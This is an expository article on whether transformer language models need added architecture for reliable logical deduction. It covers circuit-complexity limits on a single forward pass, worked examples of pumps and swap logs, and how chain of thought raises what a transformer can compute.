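# Whether neural networks need architectural support for reliable logical reasoning

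## What reliable logical reasoning requires, and what counts as architecture

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. Transformers learn from examples rather than hand-written rules of logic, yet current models answer many questions that require deduction. Researchers disagree about whether more training and computation can make such a network reliable at deduction, or whether it needs further structure, built into it or set beside it. The dispute reflects an older split between neural networks and symbolic AI, the dominant approach from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, which built programs out of explicit symbols and rules. One of the first, the Logic Theorist of 1955–56, proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Such programs apply their rules exactly, but people had to write the rules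 by hand, and the programs coped badly with anything the rules did not cover. Neural networks have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since they learn from examples and handle unfamiliar cases better but apply rules less exactly.

### A small deduction

Suppose a plant manual contains two rules: if the pump fails, the tank overheats, and if the tank overheats, the alarm sounds. A technician then reports that the pump has failed. It follows that the alarm sounds.

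The two rules and the fact are the *premises*, and "the alarm sounds" is the *conclusion*. An inference is *valid* when its conclusion is true whenever its premises are true. A valid inference can have a false premise or a false conclusion. If someone has cut the alarm's wire, the second rule is false and the alarm may stay silent, but the inference is still valid. The reverse inference, from the same two rules and a sounding alarm to a failed pump, is invalid because someone may be testing the alarm. In a plant with bad pumps, this invalid inference would still give the right answer most of the time.

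The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* describes two ways to establish validity. One is to give a *proof*, a series of small steps that each follow a fixed rule of inference. Here the proof has two steps, both of the form "if A then B; A; therefore B". The first yields "the tank overheats" and the second yields "the alarm sounds". The other way is to look for a counterexample, a circumstance in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. If there is none, the premises *entail* the conclusion. The three statements in this example can each be true or false, which makes eight circumstances. The premises are all true in only one of them, and the alarm sounds in that one, so there is no counterexample. Both methods give the same answer here, but the search grows much faster as the chain of rules gets longer. A chain of 20 such rules needs 20 steps of proof, or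 a search through about two million circumstances.

A proof system is *sound* if no proof in it leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and *complete* if every valid argument has a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) shows that elementary logic has systems with both properties. Soundness lets a simple program establish that an argument is valid by checking each step of its proof separately, without any knowledge of the subject matter.

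The proof would still work with any three statements in place of the ones about the pump, the tank and the alarm. A single rule can also cover many objects. The rule "for any x, if x is a pump and x fails, the tank that x cools overheats" applies to every pump in the plant, including a new one with an unfamiliar serial number. To use the rule, a reasoner has to assign a particular pump to x and keep that assignment throughout the step, which researchers call *variable binding*.

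### Average accuracy, worst cases and guarantees

A system's *average accuracy* is its share of right answers on problems from a particular source. *Worst-case correctness* means a right answer on every problem in a stated class. A *guarantee* is stronger because it requires a reason, available before anyone runs the system, why the system will answer every problem in the class correctly. A sound proof system comes with such a reason, which even a long record of right answers cannot supply.

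Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey from Oracle, put the first two notions side by side. Let $e(x)$ be the gap between the network's answer to problem $x$ and the right answer, and let $p(x)$ be the frequency of that problem in training. Then

$$\text{average error} = \sum_{x} p(x)\,e(x), \qquad \text{worst-case error} = \max_{x}\, e(x).$$

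The left-hand quantity is the average error over the problems that training drew on, and the right-hand quantity is the largest error on any problem at all. When answers are either true or false, coded as 1 and 0, the average error is the failure rate, while the worst-case error is 1 if the model gets even one problem wrong. A model that fails on one problem in a million therefore has the same worst-case error as a model that fails on half of them. For many uses, this worst-case standard is probably stricter than necessary.

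Some measures of reliability lie in between. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to measure, among other things, whether a system behaves the same way when it repeats a task. If $\hat p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$ over several runs, their score for consistency of outcome is the average of $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over all tasks. One system might succeed 80% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first scores 0.36 for consistency and the second scores 1. The second is much easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks it fails. Across 15 models and two sets of practical tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that gains in capability over two years had brought only small gains in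 reliability.

Repetition also lowers scores by plain arithmetic. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave models questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the scoring demanded consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%. Four independent tries at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time, so most of that drop is what one would expect from occasional errors falling at random. (Most of the wrong answers concerned pictures, so the result illustrates the measure and has little to do with logic.)

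Reliable deduction also requires valid steps, because an invalid step can still lead to a right answer, as with the alarm and the bad pumps. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) define the reliability of reasoning as the probability that, under stated conditions, a system reaches its conclusions by reasoning that is sound, grounded in checked sources, adequately complete and stable when repeated. On their definition, a system fails if it reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning, and succeeds if it notices a gap in its argument and declines to answer. This seems the right definition for logic, though reliability in this sense is hard to measure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that no procedure can reliably mark an arbitrary argument in ordinary language as correct or incorrect,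 which is why most reasoning benchmarks score only the final answer.

Rewording a rule is an easier test. "If the tank does not overheat, the pump has not failed" is logically equivalent to the manual's first rule, so swapping one for the other should never change an answer. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) reports that current language models often miss this kind of structure, and that encoding it explicitly makes their reasoning generalize better.

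### How a transformer works

A transformer handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the computation in detail. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, and each layer does two things.

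The first is *attention*, which moves information between positions. By multiplying the vectors with learned matrices, the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every position $i$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ gives a score

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and position $i$ receives the correspondingly weighted sum of the values. In the pump example, the words "the tank overheats" in the second rule could give a high weight to the same words in the first rule, and so pick up the connection to the pump. After attention, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the results of both operations to the vectors it received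 and passes them on.

One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*. In models that generate text, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and the last position yields a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, often with some randomness (so the same question can get different answers), appends it to the text and starts another pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a manual with 200 rules gives the network more positions to process in parallel than a manual with two, but no more layers to process them in sequence.

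With *chain of thought*, a model that writes "the tank overheats" as an intermediate step can use that sentence as input when it computes the next one. Each token it writes adds another forward pass.

The numbers in the matrices, the *weights*, come from training. In the first stage, the network predicts each next token in very large amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. In *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes later, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers largely use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to produce long chains of thought before they answer. If the score depends only on the final answer, an invalid derivation that happens to reach the right answer scores as high as a valid one.

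### What a network can compute, what it learns and how often it is right

People who say that a network "can" or "cannot" reason may mean any of three things. *Expressivity* is what an architecture could compute under some setting of its weights. *Learnability* is whether training finds such a setting. *Reliability* is how well the resulting system performs on problems of a stated kind. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that gives an example of each.

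Their problems look much like the pump example. Each gives a list of facts, a list of if-then rules and a query, and the network must determine whether the query follows. The vocabulary is 150 adjectives whose meanings don't matter, the wording follows a fixed template, and no problem needs a chain of more than six steps. The network was BERT, a small transformer from Google that classifies text rather than generating it.

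Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT is expressive enough for this kind of deduction. They set its weights by hand so that the first layer sorts the input into facts and rules, and each later layer carries out one round of deduction, adding any new conclusions to the proved facts. With $n$ layers, this construction solves every problem that needs at most $n - 2$ steps. Their implementation solved every problem up to depth 10.

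Training did not find that solution. The researchers generated problems in two ways. In one they picked facts and rules at random and worked out which statements followed. In the other they first decided which statements should be true and then picked facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any problem in the class, and each supplied 560,000 examples. A network that had learned the correct procedure would not care which method a problem came from, but the trained networks did, as these accuracies in per cent show:

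| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Truth values first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Truth values first | Truth values first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Truth values first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Truth values first, more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

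Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on the logical fact that adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable. Problems with many rules therefore tend to have the answer "true". A network can exploit that correlation, and many subtler ones, without deducing anything. The researchers were able to remove the correlation with the number of rules over most of its range, but they argue that removing all such correlations at once is infeasible.

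The first two rows describe the same trained network. At depth 6 its accuracy is 95.5% or 57.3%, depending on where the problems came from, and the lower figure is not far above chance. A reliability figure therefore means little without a description of the problems tested. BERT was small even in 2022 and wrote out no intermediate steps, so the experiment doesn't directly test current reasoning models. It does show that a network can be capable of representing a rule, and score almost perfectly on a test, without having learned the rule.

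### Three things that "architectural support" can mean

Researchers who call for architectural support may want to change the network itself, for example by adding a memory that layers can read from and write to, layers that carry a running state from one token to the next, or units that compute logical operations. Yuan and colleagues recommend work on all of these. They also recommend training objectives that make a network more sensitive to sharp boundaries between cases. On a strict reading, these objectives are not architecture, because they shape the network's weights but don't change the form of its computation.

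In a second sense, architectural support means changing how the layers are run while leaving the layers themselves the same. The same layers can process their own output several times before producing a token (a *looped transformer*), or a program can generate many candidate lines of reasoning and search among them. Chain of thought arguably belongs here too, since it uses a fixed network repeatedly, but most people now regard it as part of an ordinary language model. Much of the disagreement comes from where people draw that line. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* suggests that recent progress may reflect "architectural guardrails" that approximate search over separate subproblems, which would mean that some support of this kind is already in place.

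The third meaning is a symbolic component separate from the network, such as a solver that derives answers from formally stated constraints, a code interpreter, or a proof assistant that checks each step. *Attention as Binding* (2025) describes language models as delegating part of the computation to such tools. The network then has to state the problem correctly, and the component does the inference. This counts as "architecture" only if the term covers the whole system rather than just the network. Someone who thinks transformers need no new layers may still be willing to give them a solver.

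### The argument and what would count against it

The case for architectural support comes in many versions. Put in its general form, it runs:

1. Reliable logical reasoning needs chains of dependent steps whose number grows with the problem, variables that can take any value, and exact execution of every step.
2. A standard transformer does not provide these.
3. Scale, training and written reasoning do not make good the lack.
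4. So something must be added.

Yuan and colleagues come close to asserting all of it. They argue that transformers' failures stem from fundamental properties of the architecture, "not merely from training or data deficiencies", though they acknowledge that chain of thought partly helps. *Attention as Binding* makes the more cautious claim that transformers can approximate symbolic reasoning but do not inherently guarantee it, which would be true even of a model that very rarely made mistakes.

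Premise 1's claim about the growing number of steps can be challenged. A reasoner can work through a chain of 1,000 if-then rules in ten rounds, rather than 1,000 steps in order, by combining neighbouring rules in pairs (into rules such as "if the pump fails, the alarm sounds"), then combining the results in pairs, and so on. The same method works for the carries in long addition, which Yuan and colleagues give as an example of a sequential chain, and computer hardware has long used it. The premise therefore needs problems with no such shortcut, and it would be much weaker if most of the deductions people care about had one. The requirement of exactness can also be challenged, because a reasoner that catches and corrects its own mistakes can be reliable even if its individual steps are not. And if a network used some learned similarity to handle meaningless new names just as well as familiar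 ones, that would be a reason to doubt that it needs variables in the logician's sense.

The most direct evidence against premise 2 would be a setting of an ordinary transformer's weights that solves problems of every size, whereas the hand-built BERT stops at ten steps. Theorists have compared a single forward pass with shallow circuits to prove limits on what it can compute. Those results concern inputs of unlimited length, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that real models have a large, fixed maximum. A critic could therefore accept the theorems and reply that enough layers cover every problem that fits. The premise may also be a claim about learning, in which case a trained network that, unlike BERT, stayed accurate when the source of the problems changed would also count against it.

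Premise 3 is the most vulnerable to new results. It would fail if ordinary transformers with chain of thought stayed accurate, with every step valid, as problems grew longer and changed form. Scores on hard benchmarks are weak evidence either way, and they go out of date quickly. A low score may show only that the models of that year were weak. In February 2026, Yuan and colleagues cited 29.2% as the best result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In November, Kelly and colleagues cited AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

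One can also accept the first three premises and resist the conclusion. A small remaining error rate is unacceptable to someone who wants a guarantee, but someone who wants a useful assistant may tolerate it, in which case nothing *must* be added. The argument also fails if "standard transformer" means a single forward pass in premise 2 and a model with chain of thought in premise 3. Finally, the conclusion doesn't specify which kind of support is needed. In the Navier–Stokes work, formal verification means that a program checked the steps of the proof, which supports adding a separate checker but gives no reason to think that the network itself needs different layers.

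## The limit on what one pass through a transformer can compute

The second premise of the argument for architectural support is that a standard transformer cannot carry out chains of dependent steps that get longer as the problem gets larger. The best support for this premise is a theorem from circuit complexity, which studies how large and deep a circuit must be to solve a given problem. The theorem covers a single forward pass, with no written intermediate steps.

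### Circuits and their depth

A *Boolean circuit* takes a string of bits and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The wires never form a loop, so each gate computes its value once. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel hardware.

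A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every input length $n$ takes a family of circuits, one for each $n$. Theorists usually require that a simple program can generate the family and that the circuits' size grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. They classify problems by the circuit depth and the types of gates needed to solve them.

| Class | Depth | Gates | Example |
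|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant | AND, OR (any number of inputs), NOT | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | Constant | The same, plus majority gates | Parity |
| NC1 | Proportional to $\log n$ | AND, OR (two inputs each), NOT | Tracking swaps of five objects |
| P | Any depth | Any of these | Chaining if-then rules |

A *majority gate* outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of $n$. Each class contains the one above it. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because no AC0 family can compute majority. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody knows whether TC0 and P are different.

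Majority gates make it easy for a circuit to count. For example, a circuit can use them to compute a string's *parity*, which is whether it contains an odd number of ones. With some extra constant inputs, a majority gate can test whether at least $k$ of the bits are 1, and a circuit can run that test for every $k$ at once. The count is exactly $k$ if "at least $k$" is true and "at least $k+1$" is false, so an OR over the odd values of $k$ gives the parity. The circuit's depth does not grow with the length of the string.

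### The theorem and its proof

As Kolaitis and Sengupta state the theorem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and softmax attention, computing with $O(\log n)$ bits of precision on inputs of $n$ tokens, recognises only languages in TC0. A *language* here is a set of strings, and a network recognises it by answering yes to every string in the set and no to all others. Deciding whether a query follows from a list of rules is a recognition problem of this kind.

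The assumption about precision means that doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of bits to each number in the network. Attention needs some growth in precision to work as intended. With a fixed number of bits, a position could not give equal weight to all $n$ positions in a long enough input, because $1/n$ would round to zero. The growth is slow, though, and counting the positions in a window of 256,000 tokens takes only 18 bits.

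The proof builds a circuit that simulates the network. Most operations in a layer involve only a few numbers at a time, such as comparing one query with one key or applying the small network at one position. If the vectors have a fixed length, the input to such an operation is $c \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$, so it can take only $n^c$ different values. A circuit can store a table of all the outputs and look up the right one in constant depth.

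The exception is the sum in attention, where a position adds up contributions from all $n$ positions. AND, OR and NOT gates can't do this in constant depth, but majority gates can, by counting much as they do for parity. So each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth $D$ that handles all positions in parallel. Stacking $L$ layers gives a depth of $L \times D$, and since neither factor depends on $n$, the result is a TC0 family.

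Taking a majority vote over many runs of the network doesn't escape the limit. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies this for a network that must decide which of two points in a graph is connected to a starting point. The number of runs may grow as any power of the size of the graph, but each run writes only a constant number of tokens. The runs and the vote together are still a TC0 computation, since the vote adds little more than one majority gate. Under a standard conjecture about connectivity, the vote's accuracy falls towards 50% as the graphs grow.

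Conversely, Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow as a power of $n$. TC0 is therefore essentially the exact limit for very wide networks, though networks of fixed width may be able to do less.

### Five pumps in five bays

Suppose a plant has five pumps, A to E, in bays 1 to 5. A maintenance log records that workers swapped the pumps in bays 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The arrangement goes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so pump A ends up in bay 5. Anyone with a notepad can follow a log of any length this way. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) treats the same problem, with balls instead of pumps, as the standard example of hard state tracking.

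Neighbouring entries can also combine in pairs, as in a chain of if-then rules. Each pair becomes a single rearrangement of the five bays, so the number of rounds grows only as $\log n$. Five objects have only 120 possible arrangements, so each combination takes a small circuit of fixed size, and the problem is therefore in NC1.

A fixed-depth transformer would need a method that takes the same number of rounds for a log of any length. David Barrington's 1989 theorem makes this unlikely, because it shows that the swap problem is *NC1-complete*. This means that the problem belongs to NC1 and that a very simple, constant-depth circuit can translate any other NC1 problem into it. If the swap problem were in TC0, all of NC1 would be too, but most theorists think the two classes are different. If they are right, every fixed-depth transformer gets some logs wrong.

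A list of swaps can compute a logical formula, as an example with three pumps shows. Suppose pumps A, B and C start in bays 1, 2 and 3, and there are four instructions: swap bays 1 and 2 if X is true, swap bays 2 and 3 if Y is true, then repeat both in the same order. If only one of X and Y is true, its two swaps cancel out and the arrangement is still ABC. If both are true, ABC becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The arrangement therefore changes exactly when "X and Y" is true. Barrington's proof nests this construction by replacing each conditional swap with a longer list that computes a smaller formula. With five objects, one can choose the rearrangements so that each level always produces a result the next level can use.

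With fewer objects, the nesting eventually stops working. With three pumps, the first level can produce only rotations, such as ABC to CAB. Two rotations of three pumps give the same result in either order, so combining them in this way at the second level changes nothing. With four pumps, the nesting works for one more level.

That alone shows only that one encoding fails, but there is also a constant-depth method for four objects. The first stage works out, for every point in the log at once, whether the number of swaps so far is odd. The second stage uses those answers and needs only a count modulo 3. The last stage uses both sets of results and needs two more counts modulo 2. At each stage, the order of the entries matters only through the results of earlier stages, so majority gates can do all the adding in constant depth. A group of rearrangements is called *solvable* if it breaks down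 into counts like this. The rearrangements of five objects contain a group of 60 that does not, which is the smallest non-solvable group.

Merrill and Sabharwal, who had proved the TC0 limit for transformers in 2023, tested with Petty whether trained networks behave as the theory predicts. They used three problems with 60 states each: the unbreakable block of 60, a solvable group in which order still matters, and addition modulo 60, in which it doesn't. The network had to give the current state after every entry, and the researchers recorded the smallest number of layers that reached more than 90% accuracy. For both problems in which order matters, transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. (A single recurrent layer, which carries a running state from one token to the next, coped with every length.)

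The result for the first problem fits the theorem. The result for the solvable group is harder to explain, because the theorem doesn't rule out a constant-depth solution there. Merrill and colleagues suggest that ordinary transformers may be able to express only part of TC0, or that a solution may exist that training does not find. Either way, needing more layers in an experiment doesn't by itself show that a problem lies outside TC0.

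The difficulty of a task also depends on notation. Tracking a chess game is NC1-complete if the record of each move gives only the square a piece leaves and the square it enters. Standard notation also identifies the piece, which may make the task easier. Likewise, whether a story about people exchanging objects contains the five-object problem depends on how much detail each sentence gives.

### Evaluating formulas and chaining rules

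Evaluating a logical formula is a very basic task, but it is exactly as hard as the maintenance log problem, which isn't itself a deduction. An example is deciding whether "(X and not Y) or (Y and Z)" is true, given truth values for X, Y and Z. Searching for a counterexample means doing this for the premises and the conclusion in every circumstance. Evaluating formulas is NC1-complete, and the conditional swaps help explain why, since each "and" in a formula becomes one more level of nesting. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, any transformer of fixed depth will evaluate some sufficiently large formulas wrongly in a single pass.

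Deriving conclusions from if-then rules is harder still when the rules can have more than one condition. In the pump example, each rule had one condition, and neighbouring rules could combine in pairs. Many real rules have two, such as "if the pump fails *and* the backup valve is shut, the tank overheats." Deciding whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules like these is *P-complete*, meaning any problem in P can be translated into it.

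The translation is simple enough to give in full. Take any circuit and introduce two statements for each wire, "this wire is 1" and "this wire is 0". An AND gate with inputs $u$ and $v$ and output $w$ becomes three rules:

- If $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 1, then $w$ is 1.
- If $u$ is 0, then $w$ is 0.
- If $v$ is 0, then $w$ is 0.

OR and NOT gates work the same way. If the facts are the input bits, "the output is 1" follows from the rules exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Since circuits like this can solve any problem in P, a constant-depth method for chaining rules would give a constant-depth method for every problem in P.

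The argument for architectural support needs deductions that have no parallel shortcut, and deduction from a rulebook is a very ordinary example. Many rulebooks still have shortcuts, because their rules form short chains or mostly have single conditions. But no shortcut works for all rulebooks unless every problem in P has one. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT uses no shortcut and runs each round of deduction in its own layer.

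### Addition and parity are not among the impossible cases

Yuan and colleagues make a common mistake when they include multi-digit addition among the things that constant-depth transformers cannot compute. They argue that a carry has to travel from each digit to the next and that each layer moves it one position, so a network with $M$ layers fails once the chain of carries is longer than $M$, however wide the network is.

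When two numbers are added, the carry into a column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to 9. The carry is 1 if those digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. In 2,758 + 1,246, the tens and hundreds columns both add up to 9, so the carry into the thousands depends on the units, where 8 + 6 = 14. The carry is 1 and the sum is 4,004. Attention can move information between distant positions in one layer, so once a few layers have lined up the digits, it can find the deciding column in one step, no matter how many columns lie in between. Adding two numbers is in the circuit class AC0, and Merrill and colleagues note that even adding $n$ numbers of $n$ bits each is in TC0.

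Parity is a similar case. One layer can find the proportion of ones by giving every position equal weight. The next layer can attend to the position whose number equals the number of ones, and the vector for that position can record whether that number is odd.

Trained transformers do fail at these tasks. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which small transformers learned arithmetic but did badly on problems with more steps than they had seen, even though the researchers tried many variations of the data, format and training method. Weights that solve these problems exist at a fixed depth, so the failure was in the learning. Adding layers would not fix that, but better training or a better way of writing the numbers might.

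### What rests on a conjecture

The limits on swaps and formulas depend on TC0 and NC1 being different, which nobody has proved. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of AI-generated results that includes 40 families in theoretical computer science, had no titles about this question as of October 7, 2026.

Widely used conjectures sometimes turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 was that any algorithm for deciding whether a certain kind of formula can be made true takes exponential time. Researchers derived many other hardness results from it. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a faster algorithm, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes that he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it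 to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of that conjecture. None of this bears directly on TC0 and NC1, but it is a reason to keep stating the limit as conditional.

The limit on rule chaining is more secure because it needs only the weaker conjecture that TC0 differs from P. If someone found a constant-depth method for swaps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, but rule chaining could still lie outside TC0.

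The theorem concerns worst-case correctness, but the five-object problem is also hard on random logs. If the conjecture holds (in a slightly stronger form that allows for random choices), a network of fixed depth can't stay right on even two thirds of them as they get longer. This is because, when each entry can be any rearrangement, we can disguise any log as a random one. Between each pair of neighbouring entries, we insert a random rearrangement followed by its reverse, and merge each of the two with the entry next to it. We then add one more random rearrangement at the end, which is easy to undo afterwards. The log now looks completely random, but the original answer can still be recovered from it. A network that was right on two thirds of random logs could therefore solve every log in constant depth, by answering many disguised versions and taking the most common answer, which the conjecture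 rules out. This argument relies on the symmetry of rearrangements, and it doesn't carry over to the rules in a plant manual.

### Limits on how much a layer can pass along

Communication complexity gives a limit that does not depend on an unproven conjecture. Suppose a text lists which tank each pump cools, which operator looks after each tank and which telephone extension each operator has, and the network must find the extension to call about pump 7. This takes three look-ups, each depending on the one before. Mathematically, the network has to *compose* three functions.

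Communication complexity models such a task by giving each list to a different person and counting how many bits they have to exchange, and in how many rounds, to find the answer. In a transformer, each layer acts as one round, and the number of attention heads, the length of the vectors and the numerical precision limit how much information each position can take in. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu about transformers with too few layers for the number of look-ups. To compose the functions exactly, such a transformer needs vectors whose length grows as some power of the input length.

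The theorem relies on the rule that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. If the lists come in an unhelpful order, the positions that hold one list have no information about which entry will be needed, so they would have to pass on far too much. Much less is known about transformers without that rule. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that similar limits for transformers that read in both directions would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits, which would itself be a breakthrough.

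The theorem does not determine how long a text has to be before a particular model fails, because "some power" may be very small. It also does not rule out success by networks with enough layers, which can do one look-up per layer.

Some tasks only appear to be bottlenecks. Yuan and colleagues give the example of checking whether two long strings, separated by a lot of other text, are the same. Two people who each held one string would have to exchange about as many bits as the string contains. But in a transformer, each token of the second string can look up its counterpart in the first, and one more layer can check whether any pair differs, so no single vector has to carry the whole string.

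### Precision and real input lengths

The limit depends on the assumed precision. If the network has a constant number of bits of precision instead of a logarithmic number, the limit drops from TC0 to AC0. Theorists have proved that parity lies outside AC0, so the network cannot compute it. Parity is a special case of formula evaluation, so a fixed-depth transformer with constant precision cannot evaluate every formula either. Unlike the result for logarithmic precision, this one does not depend on a conjecture.

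*Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. It analyses the original two-part transformer design with fixed-format floating-point numbers and no information about token positions. The answers of such a network can depend only on how many times each token occurs, counted up to some maximum. It can tell whether a text contains exactly five copies of a token, but not whether one token is more common than another. With numbers of unlimited precision, it can do the second but not the first. The difference comes from rounding, because after enough equal terms, adding one more no longer changes a floating-point sum. Current language models do have information about positions, so the result has little direct bearing on them, but it shows how much can depend on the arithmetic.

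Real models use a fixed number format, so strictly speaking the constant-precision limit applies to them. But they also have a maximum input length, and 16 or 32 bits is roughly the precision the logarithmic model assumes at that length. The logarithmic model is therefore probably the better description for inputs of realistic size.

A maximum length weakens the theorem more for some problems than for others. A log of swaps that fits into 256,000 tokens needs at most 18 rounds of combining pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020, so large transformers have had enough depth for the five-object problem since then, at least if each round takes no more than about five layers. If such a model fails on a log that fits in its input, the theorem doesn't explain the failure, and the more likely cause is that it did not learn a correct method.

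When rules have several conditions, however, the number of rounds can be as large as the number of rules. At one layer per round, as in the hand-built BERT, a 96-layer network would handle chains of up to 94 steps, but a manual with 200 rules could contain a longer chain. Adding layers would raise the limit, but another manual might have 2,000 rules. The limit on a single pass matters most in practice for rules like these, and chain of thought is the obvious way around it.

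## Whether writing out the steps removes that limit

In theory, a transformer that writes intermediate steps and reads them back can solve every problem in P. That includes chaining rules with several conditions and tracking swaps of five objects, which a single pass probably cannot do for inputs of every length. But the transformer has to write enough steps, and it has to learn the right ones in training.

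### Why a written token adds serial computation

Within one forward pass, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A conclusion that the top layer reaches at one position can enter the bottom layer at the next position only as a written token, which every layer can then work on again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. A 96-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore apply up to 96,000 layers in sequence. Designs that feed back a hidden vector instead of a token have the same effect.

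Suppose the model in the maintenance log example writes out the whole arrangement after each entry: CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA. The second arrangement depends only on the first and on the second log entry, which swaps bays 3 and 5. With 120 arrangements and 10 possible swaps, a table of 1,200 rows covers every step. A small network inside one layer can store that table, and the table stays the same however long the log gets.

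The model also has to find the right log entry. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give a method that works at any length. Attention counts the steps written so far, and the network represents a count $k$ by the direction of the vector $(k, 1)$. Different counts give different directions, so the attention score is highest at the log entry whose number matches the count. Attention produces each count divided by the text length, but dividing both coordinates by the same amount doesn't change the vector's direction.

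This method needs very precise arithmetic. At entry 1,000, the scores for the right entry and its neighbour differ by about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, far too little for 16-bit arithmetic to distinguish them. Li and colleagues give a different construction that works with constant precision, using position vectors whose length grows as $\log n$. However, its weights depend on the input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's single network handles every length.

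Li and colleagues also trained shallow transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing among five numbers. Networks with more than a small minimum number of layers solved the problem when they used a chain. A chain also gives a network more correct answers to learn from, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers trained other networks to predict the same partial results without reading them back. Those networks did much worse.

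### What a given number of steps can solve

The results depend on how the number of written steps grows with the input length $n$:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every regular language, and anything a Turing machine can do in linear time |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

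A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because a circuit can check all the possible chains in parallel. For an input of 256,000 tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 18, and 18 yes-or-no tokens can form only 262,144 chains. For each chain, the circuit tests whether the network would have written each token after the ones before it. Only one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. A larger vocabulary makes the number of candidates a higher power of $n$, but the depth stays constant. Adding $\log n$ layers would help much more, since every layer updates the vectors at all positions, while a token adds a few bits at one. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is enough for any regular language.

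A *regular language* is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading the input once and updating its state from a table. The swap log is an example with 120 states. The method above also works for every other regular language, with one written token per state.

At the last level, each written token can be the output of one gate in a circuit. To evaluate "(X and not Y) or (Y and Z)" when X and Z are true and Y is false, a model can write "not Y: true", "X and not Y: true", "Y and Z: false" and finally "true". Li and colleagues prove that $T$ steps suffice for any circuit with $T$ gates. An ordinary computer can simulate the network's $t$ written steps with about $(n+t)^2$ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each token attends to all earlier ones. A network that writes a polynomial number of steps therefore can't solve problems outside P.

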